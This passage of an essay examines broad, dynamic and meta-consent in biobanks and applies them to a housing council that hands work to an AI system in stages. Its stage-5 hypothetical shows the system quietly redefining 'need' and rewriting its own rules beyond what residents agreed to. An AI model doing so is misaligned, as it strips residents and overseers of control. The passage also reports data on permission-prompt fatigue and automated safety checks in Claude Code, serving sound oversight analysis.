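Sheehan applies this to biobanks. A donor can't know which studies will use her blood, but the biobank can tell her who will choose them, how, and for what purpose. She is then informed about what she is agreeing to, which is an arrangement for making decisions. Broad consent "in essence is consent for governance", according to an account of international research guidelines that the European biobank network BBMRI-ERIC republished.

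A donor who knows that a committee will approve only medical research, and will turn down studies that put her privacy at risk, can predict a good deal about what will happen to her blood. She is better informed than a resident who tells the council, "Do whatever you think best," and knows nothing about how it will decide.

Fred's case is also unusually safe. His companion can choose only from the menu, so the worst she can do is order something he dislikes. He will be back in a few minutes and can refuse to eat the dish. He probably knows her well. Sheehan's argument seems right about Fred, but it weakens as the delegate gains freedom and the person who delegated finds it harder to object.

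### Is the donor informed?

Some bioethicists accept that people can delegate but deny that the result is informed consent. Vilhjálmur Árnason would use that term only when participants have been told about the aims and methods of the research. "The more general the consent is, the less informed it becomes," he writes, in a passage that Hansson quotes. Bjørn Hofmann, another critic, asks in the title of his 2009 paper whether broadening consent dilutes ethics. The critics object that donors don't know what researchers will do with their samples, which is the knowledge that would make their consent informed.

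Hansson replies that this assumes an answer to the disputed question of how much information a donor needs. If the main risks and benefits are much the same across many studies, a general description of them may be enough for her to decide. Manson (2019), in *The ethics of biobanking*, reports another reply, that all consent is to types of action. Even in an ordinary trial, participants don't consent again when one researcher replaces another.

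Both replies are fair, but they don't fully answer Árnason's point. Every description is general to some degree, and some are too general to be useful. "Medical research" covers both heart disease studies and studies that a particular donor would think wicked. Suppose a biobank uses a donor's sample in 100 studies a year for 20 years, and she would object to one in every 200. She can expect her sample to be used in about ten studies that she would have refused.

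Timothy Caulfield, a legal scholar, raises a different objection. He thinks people have a continuing right to control their samples and health information, and that broad consent doesn't let them exercise that right. Manson accepts this right but denies that broad consent violates it. He compares a donor to someone who lends a camera. The owner can forbid the borrower to use it in the rain, and can add that condition after lending it if she hears a storm warning. But she can't order the borrower to take photographs. Similarly, a donor can refuse or limit permission, but she can't make the biobank study the disease that interests her.

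Mikkelsen and colleagues defend broad consent only on certain conditions. They think consent to a biobank should tell donors about the risks, let them judge whether the research fits their values, and protect them for as long as they take part. Broad consent does well on the risks. It does worse on values, because a donor can't tell from a short description of "research" which studies she would object to, and worse on long-term protection, because people forget they joined.

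They propose making broad consent "deep" as well. The biobank would state the core values that guide its decisions and any kinds of research it excludes. Before each study, reviewers would decide whether it falls within what donors agreed to, separately from whether it is otherwise ethical. The biobank would also write to donors regularly, perhaps once a year, about recent results, newly approved studies and future plans. Under the consent form, donors' consent would no longer be valid if the biobank stopped sending these letters.

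This would not protect everyone, because reviewers judge the scope of the consent without asking each donor and will sometimes approve a study that a minority finds offensive. Clear limits would also rule out some research that donors would have welcomed. Mikkelsen and colleagues accept both drawbacks and still think broad consent is better than the alternatives, including dynamic consent, in which donors manage their permissions online.

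### What official texts require

Donors who give broad consent to a biobank don't get a description of each study, and official rules make up for this in different ways. American rules allow broad consent only for storing and reusing identifiable samples and data, so it could not cover a trial of a new drug, for example. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the consent form must describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the consent to cover what researchers later do. If the biobank won't tell donors about each study, it must say so and warn them that they "might have chosen not to consent to some of those specific research studies".

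A person who signs after reading that unusually honest warning knows that the arrangement will probably involve her in something she would have refused. If someone refuses broad consent, the American rules also forbid a review board to waive the consent requirement and let researchers use the sample anyway.

This gives institutions a reason not to ask for broad consent. A university that offers it has to keep track of each person's answer. The University of Oregon does not plan to offer it because researchers would need a sophisticated tracking system, according to the university's *Broad Consent* page. Researchers can instead ask for consent to each study, get the review board to waive consent, or remove identifying details. In the last two cases, donors may have less say than broad consent would give them.

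According to recital 33 of the GDPR, the European data protection law, researchers often can't fully identify their purpose when they collect data. People should therefore be able to consent to "certain areas of scientific research", or to only parts of a project, as long as the research keeps to recognised ethical standards. A recital is not binding in itself, as ISW Legal's *Recital 33 Consent to Certain Areas of Scientific Research* notes, but it guides how people interpret the law.

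In April 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) published draft guidelines for consultation that accept broad consent if researchers add safeguards. But researchers who want to keep data for later studies must name an area of research more specific than "scientific research", and the later work must be reasonably foreseeable.

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) makes broad consent depend on good governance. Its guideline 11 requires the consent form to explain the biobank's purpose, who can get access, how long samples will be stored, which uses the biobank foresees, and how donors can find out what happens later. An ethics committee must check every study against what the donors agreed to. If a study falls outside that agreement, researchers normally have to ask the donors again. The biobank must also decide in advance which kinds of research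 it will exclude and which it will allow only after contacting donors.

The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national doctors' associations, goes furthest. Its *Declaration of Taipei on Ethical Considerations regarding Health Databases and Biobanks* (2016) treats consent to "multiple and indefinite uses" as valid only if people have learned about the risks, the rules of access, any commercial use and the governance arrangements, among other things. An independent ethics committee must approve the biobank and then its uses of the samples, and has the right to monitor the work. The biobank also needs a plan for what happens if it closes or changes owner. The WMA is revising the declaration and held its third open expert meeting on the revision in June 2026.

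### What donors want when they know more

Rules like these protect donors only if donors know about them, and many don't. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* (D'Abramo, Schildmann and Vollmann, 2015) reviewed ten studies of people who had been through a consent procedure. In a Swedish study of 930 donors, only 64.5% knew they had agreed to donate a blood sample, and only 31.6% believed they could withdraw. In an American genome study, 54% could not correctly say who they had agreed to share their genetic data with.

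What people agree to also depends on the other options they are offered. At Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, researchers randomly gave participants in genome studies one of three consent forms. The first offered only public release of their genetic data, the second let them choose between public release and no release, and the third added restricted release to approved users. At this stage, 83.9% agreed to public release. When researchers later explained all the options to everyone and asked again, 53.1% chose public release, 33.1% chose restricted release and 13.7% did not want to share their data.

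Part of this drop is unsurprising, because some participants had first seen a form with no alternative to public release. Still, about three in ten gave up the option they had accepted after learning about the alternatives, without hearing of any scandal or new danger. A council that asks residents to accept "AI in the housing service" or wait longer for a reply should likewise expect that some of those who say yes might have preferred an AI system that was only allowed to write letters.

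Research can also offend a donor morally without harming her. De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016), in *The moral concerns of biobank donors*, call these concerns "non-welfare interests" and examine how they affect willingness to donate. Someone happy to help medical research in general may be less willing once she hears that it could include a use she thinks is wrong. Mikkelsen and colleagues imagine a donor who agrees to cancer research, assuming it won't involve cloning human tissue. Years later cloning becomes a standard technique in the field, and the biobank uses her sample without knowing she would have refused.

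Many donors nevertheless seem happy to leave the decisions to a committee. In the Swedish study, 85.9% accepted that regional research ethics committees could decide how researchers used their blood. In a study of 279 patients, mostly in Spain, about 60% wanted some limit on their consent, and support for broad consent was lower when industry paid for the research. These results are compatible, since people can want limits and be glad that a committee enforces them. But most of the Swedish donors didn't realise that they could leave.

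### UK Biobank and the stored tissue

People who joined UK Biobank agreed to let it see their medical records. For some of them, hospitals had kept tissue from old biopsies as part of the record. When UK Biobank wanted to use this tissue for research, it asked the regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, whether the original consent covered that use.

UK Biobank sent the regulator an internal survey in which about half the respondents had not realised that their records might include tissue. The regulator replied that consent should ensure people are not surprised by how researchers use what they gave. The form had not mentioned tissue, so UK Biobank might have had to contact half a million people for further consent.

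Thompson, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *The research relationship*, asked some of the donors in 12 focus groups, with 94 participants in total, between November 2022 and August 2023. Some had not known about the tissue, and some did not remember giving access to their records, but the participants supported the plan and did not want UK Biobank to ask again. On which research to allow, one of them said, "leave it up to them, it's their job". They thought more forms would waste money, turn consent into box-ticking and drive people away.

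The donor is making the same argument as Sheehan. The participants also gave reasons for their trust, including the ethics committees, the frequent reminders that they could withdraw, and the fact that they hadn't noticed any scandal. Thompson and colleagues conclude that consent is the "opening act" of a relationship, and that biobanks should worry less about the exact wording of old forms and more about maintaining that relationship.

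The focus groups are good evidence that the plan fitted what many donors had in mind, but much weaker evidence about all half a million. People who travel to a focus group about a biobank are probably among its keenest supporters, and a UK Biobank employee attended every session to answer questions after the discussion. Two of the researchers work for UK Biobank, and others have served on its ethics committee. The regulator was also partly concerned about people who would object, and 94 people who don't mind can't give permission on their behalf.

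UK Biobank also changed its oversight, and on Sheehan's view this may matter more than the tissue. When donors joined, a separate Ethics and Governance Council oversaw the project. It was disbanded in 2017, and UK Biobank set up its own advisory committee in 2018. If donors consented mainly to a way of making decisions, they have a strong interest in who makes them. The change may have done donors little harm. Hansson argued in 2008 that such special councils were unnecessary, because ordinary ethics boards already review each new study. But a donor who had relied on the original council would at least want to know that it was gone.

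### What the housing council could copy

Broad consent is easier to accept for biobanks because the risks are mostly small and similar from one study to the next, a committee stands between the donors and the researchers, and the purpose stays the same. The housing council could reproduce some of these conditions.

After a donor has given blood, the research can hardly injure her. The main danger is that someone leaks or steals her data, and the likelihood of that depends mostly on how well the biobank is run. So the biobank can describe the risk on the first day, even though it can't describe the studies. The council could do the same for a group of similar tasks, such as answering letters, sending reminders and translating leaflets, because a resident who understood the risks of one would have a fair idea of the risks of the others.

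She would learn almost nothing from this about stage 3, where a family can lose its home because of a mistake. Hansson's defence of general information holds only if everything people agree to carries roughly the same risk, which isn't the case here. One broad consent could cover the clerical work, but not the whole series of handoffs.

A committee would be easier to copy. The council could appoint a panel that includes residents and someone who understands the software, but nobody who works for the council or the supplier. Before the system took on a new task, the panel would decide whether the task fell within what residents had agreed to. It would also need the power to block the task. A biobank can stop researchers from starting by refusing to hand over samples, but the council's system already has the data it would need for ranking, so the contract would have to keep new functions switched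 off until the panel approved them.

Even a good panel would not make applicants free to refuse. The EDPB advises researchers not to rely on consent if they doubt that people can give it freely, and mentions unemployed people as an example. Someone waiting for a council home is in a similar position.

The purpose needs the most care. A biobank can pursue medical research for decades while its methods change completely. The council could choose an equally stable purpose, such as "answering routine correspondence about housing", and list what it excludes, including decisions about who gets a home. Consent to "improving the housing service" would probably fail the American test if the leaflet's only example was a letter. Every stage up to the fifth could count as an improvement, but no reasonable person would expect the phrase to cover setting the budget.

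A bolder council might ask for broad consent to stages 2 and 3 as well, and explain what could go wrong. That consent could meet Sheehan's condition well, because most councils already publish rules for who gets priority. If the system has to apply those rules, residents know how it is supposed to choose. They can't be sure it will choose that way, so the council would first have to test the system on past applications, including unusual ones, and show the panel the results.

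Stage 4 is harder because there is no agreed rule for dividing money between repairing old homes and building new ones. Councillors argue about it, and residents vote for people whose priorities they share. A resident who lets the system set the budget is like Fred leaving his order to a stranger whose tastes he doesn't know. The council could reduce the problem by having elected councillors set the priorities and using the system only to work out the sums.

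### When the delegate rewrites the rules

At stage 5, the system revises its own decision rules. Suppose residents give broad consent to a system that gives homes to the people in greatest need. After some years, the system detects that families with debts often lose their tenancies, and that finding them another home is expensive. It starts to count the chance of keeping a tenancy as part of "need". The rule still mentions need, but families with debts now drop down the list. The residents knew which values the system would use when they consented, but those values have since changed. Fred would be in the same position if his companion decided, after Fred had left the table, that Fred's health mattered more than his enjoyment.

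Not every new rule has this effect. If a biobank's committee starts meeting every week instead of every month, the biobank doesn't need to write to half a million people. Residents could likewise accept that the system will change the order in which it checks documents. A change matters if it affects the values, purposes or limits they relied on when they agreed.

Residents might also try to agree in advance to those deeper changes. Sheehan's condition would then apply again, so they would need to know how the system will revise its rules and which revisions it may not make. If the leaflet says the system may never take debts into account, and the panel can enforce this, residents have given broad consent to a limited power of revision. If the system can rewrite that limit too, they have in effect given blanket consent, however many restrictions were on the form they signed. Adding rules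 about how to change the rules doesn't help unless there is at least one rule the system cannot change.

The panel would have the same problem. It is supposed to compare each new task with what residents agreed to, but it can't if the system decides what "routine correspondence" means or writes the only reports the panel sees. The panel would have to keep the original leaflet as its standard and get some of its information from people who check the system's decisions independently.

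The council could also let the system propose new rules and have the panel adopt those that fit the original consent and send the rest back to residents. This would be more modest than stage 5, and residents could agree to it at the start because people they know how to find would still be making the decisions. If the council lets the system adopt rules on its own, the original consent covers only rules within limits the system can't alter. Once the system changes what counts as need, it is acting without the residents' permission.

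## Does asking again at each change help, and can people still say no?

If residents' consent runs out when the system changes what counts as need, the council could ask them again, for example through a website where each resident reads about the next change and switches their permission on or off. Medical researchers have run a consent website like this since 2011, so there is some evidence about how people use one.

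### Dynamic consent in an Alpine valley

The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study looks for the causes of heart, metabolic and neurological disease among the people of one valley in northern Italy. It recruited 13,393 adults between 2011 and 2018. From the start it used dynamic consent, which means participants stay informed and can give, change or withdraw permissions over time. In *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022) explain that Italian law required renewed consent for new studies and that the researchers thought the usual ways of asking everyone again would cost too much.

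New participants fill in an online form at the study centre after watching a film about the research. To join, they must agree to certain things, such as giving blood and letting researchers store it. Other choices are optional, and participants can change them at any time on a password-protected page or by phone. These include whether researchers may share their coded data with other institutions, which genetic results they want to hear about, and what happens to their samples if they die. Anyone who no longer wants the biobank to keep their blood has to leave the study.

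*The dynamic consent of the Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol* (Biasiotto, Pramstaller and Mascalzoni, 2021) describes three procedures for new projects. If the original information already described the project, researchers only announce it. If that information was not detailed enough, they notify participants and include everyone who does not refuse. If nobody foresaw the project, they include only people who actively agree. An ethics board decides which procedure applies. When researchers began inviting people back for a second round of tests in 2019, they asked them to sign a new form, because they now wanted access to medical records and permission to grow long-lived cell lines.

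By the end of 2018, only 22 participants, about one in 600, had changed any of their choices. Mascalzoni and colleagues expect more changes as the study grows, and they report that participants in a 2014 survey valued being able to change their minds. People can value an option they never use, but the low number could also mean that most participants forgot the page existed.

The second round gives some reason to suspect this. Lundin, Melotti and colleagues (2025) report in *Cohort Profile* that, of the 3,832 people who had joined by 2013, 67.1% came back and 21.3% refused, either explicitly or by not responding. Many of those who refused may not have wanted another morning of tests, and their old samples stayed in the biobank. Still, about a fifth said no or never replied when taking part required an answer and a hospital visit, while almost nobody changed a permission that stayed in place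 if they did nothing.

In an Australian genetic screening programme, whether people answered detailed consent questions depended heavily on where the questions appeared. The programme let 18,212 people answer ten questions about future research on their samples. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76.5% skipped the questions and gave broad consent instead. Most of them never opened the page, so this is weak evidence that they preferred broad consent. When the same page was a step in signing up, 75 of 86 people answered it.

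Of the people who did answer, about 78% would share their samples with universities but only 34% with companies, and more than half wanted to hear about every use. Some changed their answers, mostly within an hour. After that, changes clustered in the week after people got their test results and in the period after a notice that their choices would soon become final. News of two large data breaches at Australian companies prompted almost no one to log in.

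So the council should not expect much from a settings page. *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform*, about another Australian project, acknowledges that the effectiveness of dynamic consent is limited by people's willingness to use the platform. A dated letter saying that software will rank the resident's application unless they object would probably get more answers. In *A qualitative study of participants’ views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank*, participants were generally open to extending what they had agreed to, but often wanted researchers to ask them rather than just inform them.

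### Choosing how to be asked

Residents will differ in how often they want such letters. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm propose letting each person choose how and when to be asked for consent, which they call meta-consent. Someone might give blanket consent to publicly funded research on ordinary health records, want a separate request for each genetic study, and refuse all commercial use. A housing applicant could similarly tell the council never to ask them about letters but always to ask about anything that affects their place on the list.

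Manson, who defended broad consent with the example of a borrowed camera, argues in *The biobank consent debate* that biobanks have no duty to offer this. Participants might also prefer to get a free laptop, but that doesn't oblige the biobank to give them one. Ploug and Holm could answer that a biobank needs some consent procedure, so it may as well offer the one each person prefers. Manson replies that a country also needs some tax system, but it doesn't let each citizen choose their own. He argues that consent rules have to take account of other people, including patients who would benefit from the research.

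He expects meta-consent to be expensive even if most people choose broad consent, because the biobank must be ready to ask anyone who later switches. If 30,000 participants want a separate request for each study, a computer can contact them all instantly, but researchers still have to wait for them to respond.

Ploug and Holm also appeal to autonomy. Manson thinks this confuses respecting a person's choices with giving them more choices. Suppose the borrower of the camera says he won't be able to ring and ask before using it in the rain. The owner may dislike this and refuse to lend it, but he hasn't wronged her by proposing it. Researchers must inform people because they want to do something that would otherwise violate those people's rights. They don't have to promote autonomy in general, just as they don't have to mend a participant's leaking roof because the worry makes it harder for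 the participant to think.

In an article from Eurac Research, the institute that runs CHRIS, Mascalzoni calls all-or-nothing offers manipulation, because people who refuse unconditional consent seem not to want to do good. This is probably too harsh on biobanks, since a donor who says no loses nothing except perhaps some self-esteem. But Manson's argument depends on refusal being that easy. The owner still has her camera if she turns the borrower down, whereas a family that rejects the council's terms still needs a home and usually can't get one from another council. Whoever makes an offer has a stronger duty to give people a say in its terms when the offer is harder to refuse.

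### Who should decide what people are asked?

Some ethicists think dynamic consent is too demanding. In 2013, three Norwegian researchers, Kristin Steinsbekk, Bjørn Myskja and Berge Solberg, responded to the complaint that broad consent makes donors passive. According to The Ethics Blog (2013), they argued that dynamic consent would have hundreds of thousands of people approving or rejecting projects for the rest of their lives, while researchers could come and go as they pleased. It might also encourage donors to mistake research for personal treatment, and it would replace a shared ethical review with countless private ones.

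Biasiotto and colleagues call this a misconception, because experts at CHRIS still review each project and participants get few requests. Their argument is a good defence of CHRIS, but they also concede a lot to the critics by describing the arrangement as broad consent with strong oversight and continuing communication.

Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Medical research with human samples and health data*, question whether dynamic consent is the right remedy if broad consent leaves donors with too little information or control. A biobank can send donors news without asking for a decision each time. More occasions to choose will not necessarily make donors more autonomous, because some choices are random, careless or even morally objectionable, and these count the same as considered ones under dynamic consent. They would consider an opt-out system instead, in which researchers may use samples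 for certain purposes unless the donor refuses.

It is true that a website full of switches does not prove that donors are choosing autonomously, but the argument that a choice must be careful to count is less convincing. A patient may refuse an operation for a silly reason, or for none, and the surgeon still must not operate. If a careless refusal counts there, it is hard to see why a donor should have to think carefully before hers counts.

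Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, raise what they call the authority problem. Both dynamic consent and meta-consent let people choose broad consent, so their supporters can hardly think broad consent is wrong. They must believe that it is better for participants, rather than researchers, to determine what choices are on offer, and Sheehan and colleagues want to know why. They compare three cases:

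- **The airline:** Passengers decide whether to fly, but once the plane starts to taxi they can't get off or send it somewhere else. Safety and efficiency require this.
- **The overseas volunteer programme:** Volunteers decide whether to join, but the organisers decide what the work is and where. A volunteer can't normally leave halfway, because other people rely on her. She may be able to negotiate in special circumstances, for example if she turns out to be the only foreign woman in a mostly male village.
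- **The sandwich shop:** Customers choose every filling, because each of them is the authority on their own lunch.

Sheehan and colleagues think large-scale research is most like the volunteer programme. They argue that future patients lose out if participants keep changing their minds, and that designing research takes expertise. So researchers and an oversight body should decide what to offer, and people should then accept or decline it. Participants would keep a right to withdraw, on terms set out beforehand. The oversight body could still ask for consent again in special circumstances, such as a change in who gets access to the data.

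The council's letters are like the sandwich shop, since one applicant can have a human reply while her neighbour gets one written by software. Ranking is more like the volunteer programme, because applicants can't all be on one list if each chooses a different way to draw it up. So Sheehan and colleagues have a good argument against letting each resident design the ranking. But nobody is an expert on where the council's handoffs lead, and passengers accept the airline's authority partly because they know where the plane is going and that it will land in a few hours.

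### How people answer permission prompts

Even well-designed requests for consent can fail if people get too many of them. Wiertz and Boldt (2022), in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, describe the worry that people who keep seeing similar information stop reading it and agree out of habit. Sheehan and colleagues foresaw that participants might click yes to everything or stop replying, which would amount to "a kind of broad or blanket consent by default". They said in 2019 that this might not be a problem in practice.

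The idea has since been tried on a large scale with AI agents. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command.

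Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a practice environment and not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. This may have made them less careful overall, but it doesn't easily explain why they refused less often as a session went on.

Many real users had stopped answering the question. About 62% had at some point turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for operating system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue".

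The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting a piece of work. Many probably wanted a different approach and weren't worried about danger, but they were evidently reading the plans. A plan covers the whole job before it starts, whereas a single command may mean little to someone who has approved forty others that morning. For the council, this suggests asking residents rarely, and about whole stages rather than each software update.

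Anthropic chose to ask users less often. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans have by default used an automatic check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm the user had not asked for in 2.4% of those with the automatic check and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and flagged sessions aren't typical, but the gap in the experiment is too wide to dismiss.

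The change looks sensible as a safety measure, but consent is a separate question. A prompt gives a person the chance both to spot a dangerous action and to give or refuse permission. Software can be better at spotting dangerous actions, but it can't give the user's permission, which now comes from one setting that covers everything the check lets through. Users can switch back, and the check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secret data to an outside address. This is closer to a biobank's broad consent than to a series of specific consents, and it is at least more honest than hundreds of approvals given without thought.

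### When the adviser is also the delegate

AI could also help people understand what they are agreeing to. Barnes, Aboy and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI*, propose a system that records every use of a donor's sample in a shared digital ledger that is hard to alter. A language model explains the record to any donor who asks. Donors give broad consent at the start and can check the record or withdraw at any time, so they don't have to answer repeated requests. The system is still a proposal, and one of the affiliations on the paper is a company, AminoChain.

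A tool like this seems most useful when it has no part in the decision it explains. The language model in the proposal tells donors about research that other people chose. Coding agents are different. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf", so the software that does the work also decides when its user needs to hear about it. The experiment with the testers shows that this doesn't make the decisions bad. But a user who asks Claude whether to give it more freedom can't check the answer by asking Claude again, even if the answer is sound.

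A solicitor who drafts a will that leaves her a large gift should make sure the client gets independent advice first, even if she believes she is being fair. The council's residents would need independent advice too if the system that writes their letters also explained why it should rank their applications. They could ask a tenants' association or a model from another supplier, although two models trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes. Any adviser would also need records that the council's system did not write.

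### What people can take back

Asking again is worthwhile only if people can say no. If a resident refuses stage 3 and the system decides her application anyway, the council has informed her of the change but hasn't asked for her consent.

Research participants have a fairly strong right to refuse. Someone who leaves CHRIS can ask the researchers to destroy her samples. Sheehan and colleagues distinguish this complete withdrawal from one that only rules out future uses. Neither kind can remove her data from results that have already been published, such as a genetic study of height that combined CHRIS data with other data to cover 5.4 million people. This need not trouble her much, because she doesn't depend on the biobank and it can't use her blood after she leaves.

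Leaving an AI system can be more complicated. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) describes personal assistants that act under a standing mandate, an authorisation that lasts until the user revokes it. Revoking the mandate ends the assistant's authority to act for the user but doesn't shut it down, and a different party may hold the power to do that. The council could withdraw the software's authority over the housing list and still need its supplier to switch it off.

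According to Jenkins and colleagues, people can oversee an AI agent effectively only if they can intervene, understand the situation, have the authority to act and know what procedure to follow. Meeting all four conditions still won't help the council if nobody can do the work after the system stops.

Patients with an artificial retina called the Argus II depended on its maker, Second Sight, for support. The device sent images from a camera in a pair of glasses to electrodes in the eye, and gave some blind people limited sight. Second Sight stopped producing it and nearly went out of business in 2020. In 2022 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported that more than 350 people had received the company's retinal implants and could no longer count on repairs. One patient needed an MRI scan, but the company did not answer when the clinic tried to check whether the implant made the scan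 unsafe.

These patients had consented to surgery and could stop wearing the glasses whenever they liked. But they couldn't make the company keep its promises of support, and removing the implant would have meant another operation. A council that has let its housing officers go could become similarly dependent on its supplier. If the supplier doubles its price or drops the product, the council has to accept whatever terms it can get, and it can't honour residents' refusals because it has no way to refuse the supplier itself.

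### Can people agree never to refuse?

Perhaps residents could knowingly give up the power to say no. Ulysses did something similar so that he could hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release. Some people with bipolar disorder make a similar arrangement, known as a Ulysses contract. While they are well, they ask doctors to treat them during a future manic episode even if they refuse at the time. Dutch law provides for such directives.

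These contracts are controversial, but the case for them is strong when someone has been through several episodes and knows what harm the next one is likely to do. The doctors also give control back once the episode is over. The council's residents have no comparable experience, because they have never lived under a system that revises its own rules, and nobody has set a date for returning control to them. Ulysses could also trust his crew, who had wax in their ears and couldn't hear the song. At stage 5, the residents might have only the system itself to fill the crew's role.

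A Ulysses contract would make more sense the other way round, with the council binding itself in advance. For instance, the council could sign a contract under which the ranking function switches off every year unless residents renew it. Later councillors might find this annoying, but it would protect residents' ability to refuse.

John Stuart Mill discussed the extreme case, a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, in *On Liberty* (1859). He generally thought adults should be free to make their own mistakes, but he would not enforce this contract. Mill argued that society leaves a person's choices alone out of respect for his liberty, and that this reason doesn't apply to a choice that gives up all later use of that liberty.

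People make irreversible choices all the time, such as having children or agreeing to amputations. Nozick even thought that a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery. Mill's argument goes too far if it rules out every choice that closes off later ones. It works better as an objection to handing over the power to make choices in general. A patient who loses a leg can still decide where to live, whom to marry and which doctor to see, while a slave needs his owner's permission for all of these.

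Even stage 5 is mild compared with slavery, since residents can still vote, change jobs and leave the city. But if the system may revise the rules for objecting to it, residents have given away the power to end the arrangement along with the decisions it covers. Mill's argument does apply to that power, and it gives the council a reason to prevent the system from changing the objection procedure, even if residents would happily let it.

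### Transferring authority and abdicating it

The philosopher Arthur Kuflik asked in *Computers in Control* (1999) when handing decisions to computers is a rational transfer of authority and when it is an irresponsible abdication. He thought people could reasonably defer to greater expertise, human or machine, as long as they kept what he called background oversight. This means checking, at least from time to time, whether the expert is still doing what they authorised, and being prepared to revoke its authority if it isn't.

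On this view, the number of decisions a computer makes does not by itself determine whether a person has abdicated. A pilot may leave the autopilot on for nearly the whole flight without abdicating, if she watches the instruments and can still fly the plane. A programmer who approves every command, even one that would wipe his disk, has come much closer to abdicating.

Kuflik also warned that people magnify their own fallibility if they rely on computers so heavily that they lose touch with the experience that went into programming them. A housing officer may know from years of interviews that some applicants play down domestic violence on the form. If the council loses everyone who knows such things, the remaining staff can still read the system's reports but will be worse at noticing what is missing. Periodic review therefore needs people who could do at least some of the work themselves.

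Kuflik's test describes what the council must preserve if it wants to ask residents again and act on their answer. But the test is about responsibility, so passing it would not show that residents had consented.

### When the council can no longer take the work back

The council could take back the job of answering letters almost at once. If it stopped using the software on Friday, temporary staff could start on Monday, slowly at first. Ranking applications would be harder to take back, but still possible as long as the council kept its published priority rules, had applicants' records in a form people could read, and employed officers who still ranked some applications by hand.

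If the council does nothing to preserve the option of saying no, that option disappears during stage 3, when the last officers who can decide applications leave. After that, residents may still tick "no" and councillors may still vote to remove the system, but if they removed it, nobody could decide who gets a home for months.

At stage 4, the council could take back next year's budget only if someone still understood the housing accounts, and it couldn't undo earlier budgets. It couldn't easily buy back homes that the system had chosen to sell. At stage 5, even if officers remembered their old job, their old rules would no longer apply, and tenants would have made plans around the new ones.

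At stage 3, staying able to drop the system would cost the council money every year. Suppose eight officers used to decide 400 applications a month, and a new officer needs a year of training. If the council kept all eight, it could drop the system immediately but would save nothing on their salaries. If it kept none and then dropped the system, 4,800 applications would go undecided in the first year, and nobody in the office could train the recruits.

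The council could also keep three staff. If training the recruits took little of their time, the three could decide 150 applications a month, leaving 3,000 undecided after a year. That would be a bad year, but they could deal with the most urgent families first. The council would give up three-eighths of its saving on salaries, money it could have spent on repairs.

The three officers should decide 150 real applications each month, picked at random, without seeing what the system would have done. If they only stepped in when the system failed, they would slowly forget how to do the job. The council could also publish how often the officers and the system disagreed, so that residents would have evidence to consider the next time they were asked for their consent.

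In a good year the officers and the system would mostly agree, and the three posts would look like a waste. A councillor looking for savings could cut them without changing the software. Residents would see no change in how the council handled their applications, but the council could no longer act on their refusal. It should therefore ask them before cutting the posts.

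## Who has to agree when a handoff affects everyone?

Suppose the council does ask the city's 100,000 adults before it cuts the three posts, and only ten object. If each objection counts for as much as a patient's refusal of surgery, any one of them is enough to stop the cuts.

But keeping the posts costs money that could mend roofs, and some tenants with leaking roofs will object. If everyone affected can veto both cutting the posts and keeping them, the council can't do either. If nobody has a veto, the council can go ahead whatever people answer, so it is only surveying them, not asking for their consent.

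A patient's refusal has little effect on other people, but everyone who lives near a nuclear plant shares the risk of a meltdown, so requiring everyone's consent would let one neighbour decide for all of them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (not the Hansson who defended broad consent for biobanks) has raised this objection to using informed consent outside medicine, and van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) applies it to new technology.

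The council can't make a complete list of whom to ask, because some of the people who will need a home next year don't know it yet. A yes-or-no request also comes late, when residents can only accept or reject what the council has drafted. They might have thought of something better if the council had involved them earlier. Individual consent still suits a Dots subscriber, who deals with the company directly and can refuse without deciding for the neighbours. For a housing system, the council needs some substitute for individual consent.

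### Votes and representatives

A majority vote, the obvious substitute, could approve cutting the posts by 51,000 to 49,000 even if all 4,000 people on the housing list voted against it. The majority would be people who will get a slightly better repair budget and have no place in the queue to lose. The council could also require a separate majority among applicants. That would protect them as a group, though an individual applicant could still be outvoted by the others.

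An applicant who votes and loses has not consented, since she may have voted only because not voting would have made a bad result more likely.

Elected representatives could decide instead. Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, starts with self-driving cars. The buyer signs forms, but nobody asks the pedestrians the car might hit. He thinks a consent form for every American would be hopelessly impractical, and looks to elected officials to protect the public's interests. Unlike voters in a referendum, councillors can also demand more tests or rewrite the contract before they agree to it.

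Elected representatives may still not understand what they approve. The Swedish municipality of Östhammar had to consider an application for a nuclear waste repository that ran to about 10,000 pages, much of it highly technical. Residents also choose councillors for many reasons besides their views on software. And the public may not trust politicians much. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 39% of American adults trust neither main party to do a good job of handling AI, a larger share than favors either party on the issue.

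### Panels and whole communities

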